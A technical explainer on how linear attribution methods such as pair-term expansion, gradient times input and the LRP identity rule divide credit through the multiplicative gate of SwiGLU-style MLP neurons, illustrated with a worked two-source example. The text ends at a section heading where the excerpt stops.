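# Attributing contributions through the multiplicative gate in gated MLP layers

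## Gated MLP layers and linear attribution

A transformer language model predicts the next token by passing vectors, one per token, through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The MLP has thousands of hidden units, or neurons. In older models such as GPT-2, a neuron takes one weighted sum of its input and applies an activation function to it. Most current models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron takes two weighted sums of the same input, applies an activation function to one, and multiplies the result by the other.

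Linear attribution, a common way of studying models, explains an activation or output by giving each earlier component a share of it. The multiplication in a gated MLP layer makes this difficult because a product, unlike a sum, isn't already divided into shares. When 2 is multiplied by 3, for example, arithmetic doesn't determine how much of the 6 to assign to each number. Researchers have to pick a rule, and their choice can change which components they hold responsible for an activation.

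### The residual stream

At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. Every attention head and every MLP reads from the stream through a linear map, does its computation, and writes by adding a vector back in. Since components only ever add, the vector x that reaches a given layer is the token embedding plus the output of everything that came before:

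x = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

The decomposition is exact on every prompt, and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) also builds on this fact. Each term is a source. An attention layer's output is a sum over its heads, and an MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, so the researcher can choose sources as large as a whole layer or as small as a single neuron.

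Now suppose a later component reads the stream through a weight vector w. Its reading is w · x, and the sum carries straight through:

w · x = w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ

Source s adds w · x_s to the reading regardless of how many layers back it is, because its output stays in the sum.

### The gated MLP

Gating is older than the transformer MLPs that now use it. As *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) recounts, Dauphin and colleagues introduced the gated linear unit (GLU) in 2017 for convolutional networks. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, then put it in place of the first linear map and activation function of the transformer's MLP, and tried several activation functions in the gate. For one layer, the most widely used version computes

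MLP(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x))

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The three matrices are the gate, up and down projections. (Names vary: some papers call the up projection W_in and the down projection W_out.)

It is easier to follow one neuron at a time. Each neuron has its own row w_g of the gate projection and its own row w_u of the up projection, and computes:

g = w_g · x  (the gate reading)

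u = w_u · x  (the linear reading)

a = SiLU(g)

h = a × u = SiLU(w_g · x) × (w_u · x)

The factor a is the gate branch, and u is the linear branch, which has no activation function. Their product h is the neuron's activation. The neuron adds h times its column of the down projection to the residual stream, where this vector becomes another source of input to the layers above.

SiLU, also known as Swish, is the function SiLU(g) = g × σ(g), where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) is the sigmoid. For large positive g, the sigmoid is close to 1 and SiLU(g) is close to g, so the neuron behaves almost like the product g × u. For very negative g, SiLU(g) approaches zero. In between, it dips to a minimum of about −0.28 near g = −1.28, so the gate branch can output small negative values.

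A gated MLP with SiLU in the gate is a SwiGLU layer, and one with GELU is a GeGLU layer (Shazeer spells it GEGLU). SiLU and GELU are both smooth relatives of the ReLU function, max(0, g). Using ReLU itself gives ReGLU, and using no activation function gives a bilinear layer. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) treats SwiGLU, GeGLU and ReGLU as one formula with different activation functions. This is the right way to see them for attribution because all these layers contain the product.

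SwiGLU dominates among models whose designs are public. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 as users of it, and Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, add OLMo. Google's earlier PaLM also used it, while its open Gemma models use GeGLU. Most of these models were released in 2024 and 2025, but *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (August 2026) still treats SwiGLU as a common design for decoder-only language models. Gating spread because Shazeer's variants beat the ungated MLP in his tests, though theorists have not settled why it helps.

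### Circuit graphs and how to score them

Researchers who trace a behaviour through a model usually present the result as a graph. A node is one unit of the computation: an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron, or a feature extracted by a separately trained dictionary. An edge connects two nodes when the output of the first can contribute to the second. The two nodes need not be in adjacent layers, because the residual stream carries each layer's output to all later layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph responsible for a given behaviour.

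Gated neurons matter most when the nodes of a circuit are neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses each neuron's activation before the down projection as a node, so the node's value is exactly h, and counts the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. On a test of subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of these activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the coordinates of the MLP's output. That is a good reason to work with h, but attribution then has to handle the product that defines h.

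To find a circuit one needs a score for each node or edge. The most direct is activation patching, which replaces an activation from one prompt with its value from another and measures what happens. Take the prompt "The parents", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is", and a corrupted version, "The parent". Let L be some number computed from the output, here the logit (the model's raw score) of "are" minus that of "is". In the notation of Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, the effect of an activation e is

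L(x_clean | do(e = e_corr)) − L(x_clean)

where "do" means that the experimenter sets e by hand and lets the rest of the model run. Syed and his co-authors rank edges by the absolute value of this difference. It is a real intervention, but each activation needs its own forward pass, and a large model has millions of them.

Attribution patching estimates the same quantity from a gradient:

(e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

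with the derivative taken on the clean prompt. This is the first-order term of a Taylor series. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every edge at once, after which the researcher sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k.

On a docstring-completion task, Syed and colleagues found that attribution patching's estimates correlated weakly with the results of true activation patching (R² = 0.27) and tended to overstate the effects, by their reading about twofold. Its ranking of edges still recovered known circuits better overall than the slower patching-based search they tested against, so a score can be useful for finding circuits even when it is wrong about how much an edge matters. The docstring model is small and has only attention layers, so none of the error on that task comes from gating.

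Gradient times input does without the second prompt. It gives a source with value v the share

v × ∂m/∂v

of a target m. For a source that is a vector, the product becomes a dot product, x_s · ∂m/∂x_s. This is attribution patching with zero as the replacement value, apart from the sign: patching measures the change when the source goes away, gradient times input the amount credited to its being there. The target need not be the model's output. If m is the activation of a later neuron t, the same formula gives the weight of the edge from s to t, v_s × ∂v_t/∂v_s.

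If the target is a linear function of the sources, with no constant term, the shares add up to the target's value. This property is called conservation, or completeness in many papers. The contributions can be called "shares" only because they add up this way.

*ADAG* (2026) describes a pipeline that keeps a neuron in the graph only if its attribution exceeds a set fraction of the target. Arora and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5% of the sum of the top five logits when they traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas, and 257 neurons passed. A rule that moves credit from one source to another can therefore push a neuron over the threshold or drop it from the graph. The rule also affects edges. Arora and colleagues calculate how much of the final logits flows through an edge by multiplying the edge's share of its target neuron by that neuron's score,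 so the way credit is assigned inside one gated neuron affects everything that feeds into it.

### Freezing the normalisation scale

One complication comes before the product. A layer does not read the residual stream raw. The model first rescales it, and in Llama-style models it does so with RMSNorm, which divides x by its root mean square (plus a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero):

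x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, but those weights are fixed after training, and one can absorb them into w_g and w_u. Elhage and her co-authors did the same with the older layer normalisation, whose mean subtraction is also linear. Only the divisor remains, and it depends on all of x and therefore on every source together.

If we differentiate through the divisor instead of holding it constant, the gradient-times-input shares of the gate reading g sum to zero, ignoring ε. Scaling every source by the same positive factor scales x and its root mean square equally, so g doesn't change and its derivative along x is zero. The shares add up to that derivative, x · ∂g/∂x. A neuron with a gate reading of 2 would therefore get shares that sum to 0. These shares correctly describe how g responds to small changes in each source, but they are useless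 for explaining where the 2 came from.

The usual remedy is to freeze the divisor, that is, to treat it as a constant r equal to its value on the prompt and let no credit flow through it. Then

g = (w_g · x₁)/r + (w_g · x₂)/r + … + (w_g · xₙ)/r

and likewise for u. Both readings are linear in the sources again and conservation holds for each. Arora and colleagues freeze the scale for this reason. So do Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, who freeze the attention patterns too.

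A source with a large output raises the divisor and so shrinks every other source's contribution, but freezing the scale hides that influence. Elhage and colleagues also point out that paths through different sets of layers pick up different scale factors, which makes their sizes hard to compare. With attention frozen, the graph shows what information the heads carried but not why they attended where they did. Most researchers accept these limitations because the alternative is to attribute everything at once.

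*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al.) replaces the MLPs with transcoders, trained substitutes whose features each read the residual stream through a single linear projection. With those quantities frozen, a feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. In the model's own gated neurons, freezing the scale makes g and u linear in the sources, but the neuron then multiplies them, so its output is still not linear in the sources.

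### One reading or two

An ungated neuron computes one number, p = w · x, and outputs f(p), where f is the activation function. A source s that contributes x_s to the input x adds w · x_s to p. Elhage and colleagues use this decomposition to work out how much each input token excites or inhibits a neuron, either directly or through an attention head.

The activation function causes little trouble for attribution here. An attribution method can turn shares of p into shares of f(p) by multiplying them by a slope. The choice of slope is debatable, but the same slope multiplies every source's share, so any nonzero slope preserves the ratios between them. If one source adds 3 to p and another adds −1, their shares of the output are in the ratio 3 to −1. A negative slope flips both signs but doesn't change their ranking by size.

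A gated neuron has two readings, the gate reading g and the linear reading u. A source may contribute to only one of them, but many sources will contribute to both, possibly with opposite signs. A linear method now needs two slopes, one for each reading. These slopes no longer cancel when sources are compared, so which source ranks first can depend on the ratio between them.

Even when a neuron's gate and up weights are similar, its gate reading g and linear reading u can't be treated as one number, because they can still differ in sign. Gerstner and Schütze found an example in the final layer of OLMo-7B. The neuron's gate and up weights point in very similar directions, so they expected g and u to share a sign most of the time. But over a sample of about 20 million tokens, 67.7% of its activations had a positive g and a negative u. The neuron writes in the direction of the word "again",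 and its most interpretable activations came when both readings were negative (17.34% of cases). SiLU then makes the gate branch slightly negative, the product of the two negatives is positive, and the neuron promotes "again" in contexts like "once again". In such a case, a source that lowers u raises h. This is one neuron, picked because it was interesting, so it is weak evidence of how often the readings diverge across a model.

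We illustrate the problem with an invented neuron that has two sources, A and B, and no bias. We use the same numbers for every rule. The contributions below already include the frozen normalisation scale.

| Source | Adds to gate reading g | Adds to linear reading u |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 3 |

In the forward pass, the gate reading is g = 3 − 1 = 2, and σ(2) is 0.881, so the gate branch is a = SiLU(2) = 1.762. The linear branch is u = 1 + 2 = 3. The activation is h = a × u = 5.285, using the unrounded value of a.

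Only A contributes positively to the gate. B's contribution to the gate is negative, but B supplies two thirds of the linear reading that the gate multiplies. Both columns of the table are exact, yet the rules divide the 5.285 differently between A and B.

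## Expanding a gated neuron into pairs of sources

We can divide the 5.285 between A and B in many ways, but the terms that add up to it are easier to agree on. The neuron multiplies two sums, and expanding that product gives terms that can each be traced to particular sources. This is a case of path expansion, which is simplest in a network that contains no products of activations.

### Paths in a linear network

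Suppose every layer is a linear map that adds its output to the residual stream. The first layer reads the embedding x₀ and adds M₁x₀. The second reads the sum of the two and adds M₂(x₀ + M₁x₀). The stream then holds

x₀ + M₁x₀ + M₂x₀ + M₂M₁x₀

Each term is a path, a chain of components from the embedding to the output. One path skips both layers, two go through a single layer, and the last goes through both. A path's contribution is the embedding multiplied by each matrix along the path. The output is exactly the sum of these contributions, so a source's share is the sum of the contributions from paths that start at that source.

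Elhage and colleagues applied this expansion to transformers made only of attention layers, which are linear once the attention patterns are fixed. Their two-layer model has a direct path, a path through each head, and a path through each pair of heads in successive layers. The number of two-head paths grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of three-head paths with the cube. To avoid inspecting long paths one by one, they saved the attention patterns and re-ran the model with stored head outputs, which cuts off every path above a chosen length. The change in loss measures the combined effect of all paths of one length. The two-head paths in the two-layer model had little effect on the loss.

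Earlier analyses left out MLP layers because, according to Sharkey (2023) in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, nobody could write those layers in linear form. A gated layer comes closer to linear form than an ordinary MLP does, but each of its terms involves two sources.

### One term for every ordered pair

Since SiLU(g) = σ(g) × g, the activation of a gated neuron is h = σ(g) × g × u. Both g and u are sums over sources:

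h = σ(g) × (w_g · x₁ + … + w_g · xₙ) × (w_u · x₁ + … + w_u · xₙ)

Now freeze σ(g) at its value on the prompt. Arora and colleagues do this in their replacement model, where they treat SiLU as its input times a frozen sigmoid (the alternative, using the derivative of SiLU, belongs with gradient times input). With that factor constant, every source in the first bracket multiplies every source in the second:

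h = Σᵢ Σⱼ σ(g) · (w_g · xᵢ) · (w_u · xⱼ)

The expansion has one term for each ordered pair of sources. In the term "i gates j", source i supplies the gate reading and source j supplies the linear reading. The order matters because "i gates j" and "j gates i" use different weights. A source can also gate itself.

For the worked neuron, with σ(2) = 0.881, the four terms are:

| | A in the linear branch (1) | B in the linear branch (2) |
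|---|---|---|
| A in the gate branch (3) | A gates A: 2.64 | A gates B: 5.28 |
| B in the gate branch (−1) | B gates A: −0.88 | B gates B: −1.76 |

The four terms add up to 5.285, apart from rounding. The term "A gates B" equals the whole activation only because the other three happen to cancel with these numbers.

Each entry in the table is a gate contribution times a linear contribution times the same constant, so every row is a multiple of every other row. A neuron with n sources has n² terms, but 2n contributions and one sigmoid value are enough to compute any of them. This structure also means that if "A gates B" and "C gates D" are both large, then "A gates D" and "C gates B" can't both be small. A model therefore needs at least two neurons to pair A only with B and C only with D.

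### What a single score per source leaves out

A conventional attribution graph gives each source one number, so it must combine n² terms into n scores. In the example, "A gates A" naturally goes to A and "B gates B" to B. The remaining 4.40 is in the two mixed entries, which depend on both sources. Conservation fixes only the total, so it doesn't determine how to divide this 4.40 between A and B.

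Attribution rules differ in how they reduce the table to one score per source. Summing each row credits the mixed entries to the gating source, while summing each column credits them to the gated source. Freezing one branch produces these same sums. Other rules divide each entry between its two sources. Some also let the sigmoid vary, which changes the entries before they are summed.

Collapsing the pair table into one score per source loses information under any rule. Take two neurons without an activation function. In the first, A adds 4 to one reading only, and B adds 1 to the other only. In the second, A and B each add 1 to both readings. Both neurons have an activation of 4, but the first has a single pair entry of 4 and the second has four entries of 1. Dividing each entry equally between its two sources gives A and B a score of 2 each in both neurons, even though removing A would reduce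 the first neuron's activation to 0 and the second's to 1.

### Exact in bilinear layers, conditional in SwiGLU

A bilinear neuron has no activation function and computes (w · x)(v · x), so its expansion needs no frozen sigmoid. The term for sources i and j depends only on those two sources and the weights, so changing a third source does not affect it.

Sharkey uses this property to sort layers into three kinds. In a linear layer, each input feature contributes independently. In an "additively pairwise" layer, such as a bilinear layer, the output is a sum of interactions between two features at a time. In a fully nonlinear layer, such as an ordinary MLP, each feature's contribution depends on all the others in a way that can't be broken into a sum. Sharkey rewrites an ordinary MLP as its linear pre-activation times a correction factor, which is the activation function's output divided by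 its input. He objects that finding this factor requires running the input through the layer, so an explanation that starts from the factor assumes the part that was hard to explain.

His objection concerns ordinary MLPs, but it also applies to the gate branch of a SwiGLU neuron, where the correction factor is σ(g). Every source contributes to g, and so affects every entry in the table. The pair terms still add up to h on the prompt where the researcher froze the sigmoid, but they can mislead about what would happen if a source were missing.

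The worked neuron shows how far off they can be. Without B, the table leaves only "A gates A", or 2.64. The real neuron would have a gate reading of 3 and a linear reading of 1, which gives 2.86, so the table is fairly close. Without A, it leaves "B gates B", or −1.76. But the gate reading would now be −1, where the sigmoid is 0.27 instead of 0.88, and the real activation would be −0.54. A bilinear neuron with the same readings has no such error: the terms 3 and −2 are exactly what it computes from A alone and from B alone. (The frozen normalisation scale is a second conditional factor, and bilinear layers have it too.)

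In a ReGLU neuron, the factor is 1 when the gate reading is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the table stays correct as long as the gate reading doesn't change sign. In a GeGLU neuron, the factor is smooth, much like the sigmoid.

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) turned the pair expansion into a working method. It writes each neuron as an interaction matrix, w vᵀ, whose entries measure how strongly each pair of input coordinates interacts. Only the symmetric part of the matrix affects the output, because swapping w and v leaves the product unchanged. For a bilinear neuron one can therefore merge "A gates B" with "B gates A" without changing the output. In SwiGLU the order matters, so swapping the two readings of the worked neuron would change its activation from 5.285 to 5.715.

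If the layer has biases, each bias acts as an extra source whose value is always 1. Pairing a bias with a real source gives a term that involves only that source, and pairing the two biases gives a constant. Without biases, a bilinear layer has only pair terms. Pearce and colleagues found that leaving out biases did not hurt their language models, though biases helped greatly on one toy image task.

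Their best example of what pairs reveal comes from a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on simple children's stories. They used sparse autoencoders, a kind of trained dictionary, to get features before and after an MLP layer, then computed the interactions between them. One output feature, which they call "not-good", is active on words like "not" and "never" and reverses the sentiment of the words the model goes on to predict. Input features for negation interact strongly with input features that promote negative words, but neither kind interacts much with itself. The layer behaves like an AND gate, which needs both inputs. A separate score for each source would show that both are important, but not that neither works alone. They say they cherry-picked this circuit, so it shows that such circuits can exist but is little evidence of how common they are.

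Most models people want to study are not bilinear. Pearce and colleagues compared small transformers and found that SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes through the data than bilinear layers to reach the same loss, but had no advantage when both designs got equal training time. They also converted an existing SwiGLU model, TinyLlama-1.1B, by replacing σ(g) with σ(βg) and lowering β from 1 to 0 during further training. At β = 0 the factor is one half for every input, so it no longer needs to be frozen. After 400 million tokens, the loss was about 0.05 higher than in a copy that had the same extra training without the change. That increase is modest, but the converted model is a different model, so a circuit found in it may not exist in the original.

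### How fast the terms multiply

Arora and colleagues' circuit for the state-capital prompt had 257 neurons. If one of them received input from all 256 others, it would have 65,536 pair terms. A computer can easily calculate that many terms for one neuron from 512 contributions, but there are too many for a person to read.

The expansion gets more complicated when the sources are themselves gated neurons. Explaining "A gates B" in terms of the embeddings means expanding both A and B into pairs, then combining every pair from A with every pair from B. A path is then a tree instead of the chain it would be in a linear network. The tree splits in two at every gated neuron, with one branch for the gate reading and one for the linear reading.

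The smallest possible case has a single token embedding and one neuron per layer, with all sigmoids and normalisation scales frozen. If the residual stream holds T terms, the next gated neuron adds T² more, so the stream holds 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 terms after one, two, three and four layers. With linear units instead, the counts would be 2, 4, 8 and 16. Real models have thousands of neurons per layer and dozens of layers, so they would produce far more terms.

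Attention heads add more sources even in a shallow model. Sharkey works out the full expansion for a transformer with one attention layer and one bilinear MLP. Both branches of each MLP neuron receive input from the embedding and every head, so with 12 heads each neuron's expansion has 13² = 169 terms. He leaves the lengthy two-layer expansion as an exercise for the reader.

Pearce and colleagues reduce the number of terms by using eigenvectors as the sources. For a given output feature, they combine the interaction matrices of all the neurons and find the eigenvectors of the result. In that basis the mixed terms disappear, and the output is a weighted sum of squares, one per eigenvector. In three bilinear language models, approximations using only the top two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 for most output features, counting only inputs where the feature was active. This suggests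 that most of the n² terms are redundant. But each eigenvector is a direction in the residual stream that generally mixes many heads and neurons, so the method doesn't measure how much any one of them contributes.

### Graphs with pair edges

A pair edge would join two sources to one target, whereas an ordinary edge has only one source. One source would be marked as the gate input and the other as the linear input. Mathematicians call this a directed hyperedge. The worked neuron would have four of them, weighted as in the table, and in two of them the same source would serve as both inputs.

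Pruning such a graph needs care. Dropping every pair smaller than 20% of the activation would remove only "B gates A". Because that term is negative, the remaining three would add up to 6.17, more than the activation of 5.285.

Recent tools mostly avoid pair edges. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces the MLPs of Gemma-3-4b-it with transcoders, so the gated product never enters the graph. *ADAG* keeps the original neurons but blocks gradients through the MLPs between source and target. This prevents the tree from branching at intermediate layers, and each edge still gets a single number.

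Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, list whole paths by name, from input token to output. They tested the method on GPT-2 and Pythia, whose MLPs are ungated, so it didn't have to handle a product there. The number of paths still grows rapidly with depth, so they drop any path whose credit falls below a threshold and store at most 2,000 per traced component. Attention does contain products, and their results show what can happen when a method follows only one factor. On 100 GPT-2 small prompts where the model has to name the right person, tracing credit through the attention keys alone put that person's name first in 21% of cases. Dividing credit equally among queries, keys and values raised this to 97%. The keys-only version ignores the values as well as the queries, so the query–key product can't account for the whole gap.

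The closest thing to a working pair graph is also for attention. An attention score is a product of a reading at one token position (the query) and a reading at another (the key). *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) expands this score into pairs of features, sorts the pairs by size, and displays them next to the graph edges that the attention head carries. One prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends at "Aunt Mary". Query features for "Mary" interact with key features for "token after 'Mary'", and features for an aunt's or uncle's name interact with each other, but interactions between these two groups are weak. The pairs therefore show two separate reasons to attend to "Sue", which per-feature scores would have blended. A single gated neuron's table could not separate two reasons this way, because its rows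 are all multiples of one another.

Kamath and colleagues also had to limit the number of paths through attention heads, which grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They place a set of features at every layer so that no edge crosses more than one layer, but this makes their attributions through MLP layers nonlinear. For those layers they use gradients, which give one number per source, instead of expanding pairs.

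## What gradient times input does to a product

Gradient times input collapses the pair table using the product rule, which has one term for each factor. For a gated neuron, the attributions from these two terms sum to about twice the neuron's activation.

### Credit through both branches

Let g_i and u_i be the amounts that source i adds to the gate reading and the linear reading. In the worked neuron, g_A = 3 and u_A = 1. Scaling source i up slightly moves both readings, in proportion to g_i and u_i, and the share of source i is the rate at which h changes as a result:

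share of i = u × SiLU′(g) × g_i + a × u_i

Here SiLU′(g) is the derivative of SiLU at g. The first term is the credit through the gate branch, and the second is the credit through the linear branch. Each term is scaled by the value of the other branch, so a source that contributes only to the linear branch gets no credit if the gate branch is zero, however large its contribution.

The derivative SiLU′(g) is the slope of the tangent to the curve at g. An alternative is the secant slope, SiLU(g)/g, which is the slope of the line from the origin to the point on the curve at g. Since SiLU(g) = g × σ(g), the secant slope is σ(g), which is what freezing the sigmoid uses as the slope. It's easier to start with the secant slope, because then any failure of conservation comes from the product alone.

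The secant slope for the neuron in the worked example is 0.881. Source A gets 3 × 0.881 × 3 through the gate branch and 1.762 × 1 through the linear branch, for a total of 9.69. Source B gets −2.64 through the gate branch and 3.52 through the linear branch, for a total of 0.88. The two shares sum to 10.57, exactly twice the activation of 5.285.

### Why the shares add up to 2h

Arora and colleagues prove in an appendix that this happens for every gated neuron with a frozen sigmoid, and they do it in two ways. One is direct computation. The gate contributions g_i add up to g and the linear contributions u_i add up to u, so the shares add up to

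u × σ(g) × g + a × u = u × a + a × u = 2h

Their other proof uses Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. A function f is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by α multiplies its output by α^k. Differentiating f(αx) = α^k f(x) with respect to α, then setting α to 1, gives

x₁ · ∂f/∂x₁ + … + xₙ · ∂f/∂xₙ = k f(x)

The left side is the sum of the gradient-times-input shares. With the sigmoid frozen, doubling every source doubles both readings and quadruples h, so the degree is 2 and the shares add up to 2h.

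Euler's theorem also applies to the earlier cases. A linear reading has degree 1, so its shares sum to the reading itself. A reading taken after RMSNorm has degree 0 if the divisor isn't frozen and ε is ignored, so its shares sum to zero. A bilinear neuron has degree 2, and there is no activation function to freeze.

A bias breaks the theorem's condition because it stays the same when the sources grow. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) avoid this by treating biases as sources too. They prove that if the shares for each of two functions add up to that function's value, the shares for their product add up to twice the product's value. They study vision transformers, but they name SwiGLU as one of the operations that cause the problem.

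The pair table shows where the extra credit comes from. The gate term in A's share is the sum of A's row, and the linear term is the sum of A's column. "A gates B" is in A's row and B's column, so A and B each get the full 5.28. "A gates A" is in both A's row and A's column, so A gets it twice. Every entry is therefore counted twice, so the total is twice the activation.

Counting a product twice is correct if the question is how much removing each factor would change the result. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Setting any one factor to zero removes the whole 24. Gradient times input also gives each factor 24, so here its scores exactly match the effect of removing each factor. But the three scores add up to 72, so they can't be shares of 24.

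### The true derivative of SiLU

Plain gradient times input uses the tangent slope, and this changes the total again. Differentiating g × σ(g) gives

SiLU′(g) = σ(g) + g × σ(g) × (1 − σ(g)) = σ(g) × (1 + g(1 − σ(g)))

The tangent slope is the secant slope plus a correction for how the sigmoid itself responds to g. If we put it into the share formula and sum over sources, the gate branch contributes h × (1 + g(1 − σ(g))) and the linear branch contributes h. The total is

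h × (2 + g(1 − σ(g)))

In the worked neuron the tangent slope is 1.091. A's share rises to 11.58 and B's falls to 0.25, for a total of 11.83, or 2.24h. The activation accounts for 5.285 of this, the double count for another 5.285, and the sigmoid's response for the remaining 1.26. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) derives the last two, which are errors, separately for Mamba, a non-transformer language model architecture that also has SiLU gates. It calls the double count a "spurious doubling". For SiLU on its own, the paper finds that the excess is the derivative of the sigmoid times the square of its input, times whatever multiplies SiLU's output. Here that is 0.105 × 4 × 3 = 1.26.

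The size of the excess depends on the gate reading:

| Gate reading g | Secant slope | Tangent slope | Total credit with the tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 1.027 | 2.03h |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1.091 | 2.24h |
| −1.28 | 0.218 | 0.000 | 1.00h |
| −2 | 0.119 | −0.091 | 0.24h |
| −3 | 0.047 | −0.088 | −0.86h |
| −5 | 0.007 | −0.027 | −2.97h |

For positive gate readings, the total is between 2h and 2.28h, and it approaches 2h as the gate opens further. For negative readings, SiLU reaches its minimum at about g = −1.28, where the tangent slope is zero, so the gate branch gets no credit and the total is exactly h. Conservation holds there by accident. Below that point, SiLU rises as g becomes more negative, so the tangent slope is negative while the secant slope is still positive, and the two methods give opposite signs to all credit flowing through the gate branch. Below about −2.22, the gate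 branch's credit is larger in magnitude than the linear branch's, so the total has the opposite sign to h.

Changing one number in the worked neuron shows what this does to individual sources. If B adds −5 to the gate reading instead of −1, g becomes −2, u stays at 3, and h becomes −0.715. For each source, the last column below gives h minus the activation the neuron would have without that source.

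| Source | Share with the tangent | Share with the secant | Effect of its presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.06 | 0.83 | −0.65 |
| B | 0.88 | −2.26 | −3.57 |

With the tangent, A appears to lower the activation and B to raise it. The secant reverses both signs. Both sources actually lower the activation, so each method gets one sign right. The secant at least attributes the negative activation mainly to B, which closed the gate.

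The tangent slope never falls below about −0.10, so these errors are small unless u is large. But a circuit-finding method can't assume u is small, because the linear branch has no activation function to limit it.

### The identity rule

Researchers who want conservation usually replace the tangent with the secant. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) calls this the identity rule and applies it to both SiLU and GELU. The rule passes all credit at the activation function's output to its input unchanged. For SiLU, this means freezing the sigmoid, as in the pair expansion, and for GELU, it means freezing the cumulative normal distribution.

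The rule is easy to implement. The forward pass stays the same, but the program detaches the sigmoid from the gradient computation, so backpropagation multiplies by σ(g) instead of SiLU′(g).

It comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass an output's value backwards through a network, one layer at a time, while trying to keep the total constant. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that one standard version of LRP is gradient times input with every activation function's derivative f′(z) replaced by f(z)/z. If f(0) = 0, this ratio is the average slope of f between 0 and z. SiLU(0) = 0 and SiLU(g)/g = σ(g), so σ(g) is the average slope of SiLU between 0 and g, while the derivative is the slope only at g.

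For ReLU, the two slopes are equal except at zero. So when a ReGLU neuron's gate reading is nonzero, plain gradient times input gives a total of exactly 2h (which is 0 if the gate is closed), and the identity rule changes nothing.

The rule doesn't suit every gate. The original GLU uses a plain sigmoid in the gate, and σ(g)/g grows without limit as g approaches zero, reaching 5.2 at g = 0.1 and 50 at g = 0.01. Ancona and colleagues found that this version of LRP gave meaningless attributions in networks with sigmoid activations, and suspected that these large ratios were the cause. Gating alone doesn't produce a doubling. With the true derivative, the original GLU's shares add up to h × (1 + g(1 − σ(g))), which approaches h as g becomes large, because a saturated sigmoid barely responds to its input. The doubling in SwiGLU occurs because its gate branch keeps growing with g.

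The identity rule sacrifices sensitivity, so it doesn't accurately describe how h responds to small changes. If source A in the original worked neuron grows by 1%, h rises by 0.116, as the tangent predicts, whereas the secant predicts 0.097. The full derivative is the correct tool for small changes. With a closed gate, the secant can get the direction wrong. In the modified neuron with g = −2, a small increase in A makes h more negative, but the secant gives A a positive share.

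Ancona and colleagues distinguish local attribution methods, which describe the response to tiny changes around the input, from global ones, which describe a feature's effect relative to a baseline. They illustrate local attribution with a model of future capital, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so another dollar adds more to future capital in the second investment. But which investment contributes more to the total also depends on how much went into each. Multiplying the slope by the input turns a local attribution into a global one when the model is linear. In a curved function like SiLU, the slope at the endpoint can misrepresent the rest of the range, and the secant is an attempt to fix this. Mehri and colleagues similarly argue that ordinary gradients overemphasize modules that are locally sensitive.

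In the original worked neuron, the secant comes closer than the tangent to the effect of removing a source, though neither comes very close. Removing A lowers h by 5.82, but the secant attributes 9.69 to A and the tangent attributes 11.58. Removing B lowers h by 2.43, but the secant attributes 0.88 to B and the tangent attributes 0.25. Most of A's excess comes from the double count, which the choice of slope can't remove.

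The rule can also make scores depend on how the programmer wrote the model. Two programs that compute the same function have the same derivatives, so gradient times input gives their inputs the same scores. Modified rules don't guarantee this. You et al. prove that a rule that divides credit equally at each multiplication gives different scores for (x₁x₂)x₃ and x₁(x₂x₃). The identity rule has a similar weakness because the researcher has to choose to freeze σ(g). SiLU(g) is itself the product of g and σ(g), and the mathematics doesn't require treating that product differently from the product of a and u.

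The practical effect of the choice of slope is less clear than the algebra suggests. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the corrections in *MambaLRP* by removing them one at a time. They masked inputs in order of their scores and measured how much faster the model's output fell when they masked the highest-scoring inputs first than when they masked the lowest-scoring ones first. On a film-review task, the full method scored 1.978, where higher is better. The score fell to 1.943 with the tangent for SiLU instead of the identity rule, and to 1.721 without the correction for the gate's double counting. For an image model, the corresponding scores were 4.715, 4.618 and 4.022. Double counting therefore lowered the score more than the tangent slope did in both models. Mamba's gate multiplies the output of a recurrent component instead of a second linear reading, so the sizes of these effects may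 not carry over to SwiGLU.

### A factor of two at every gated layer

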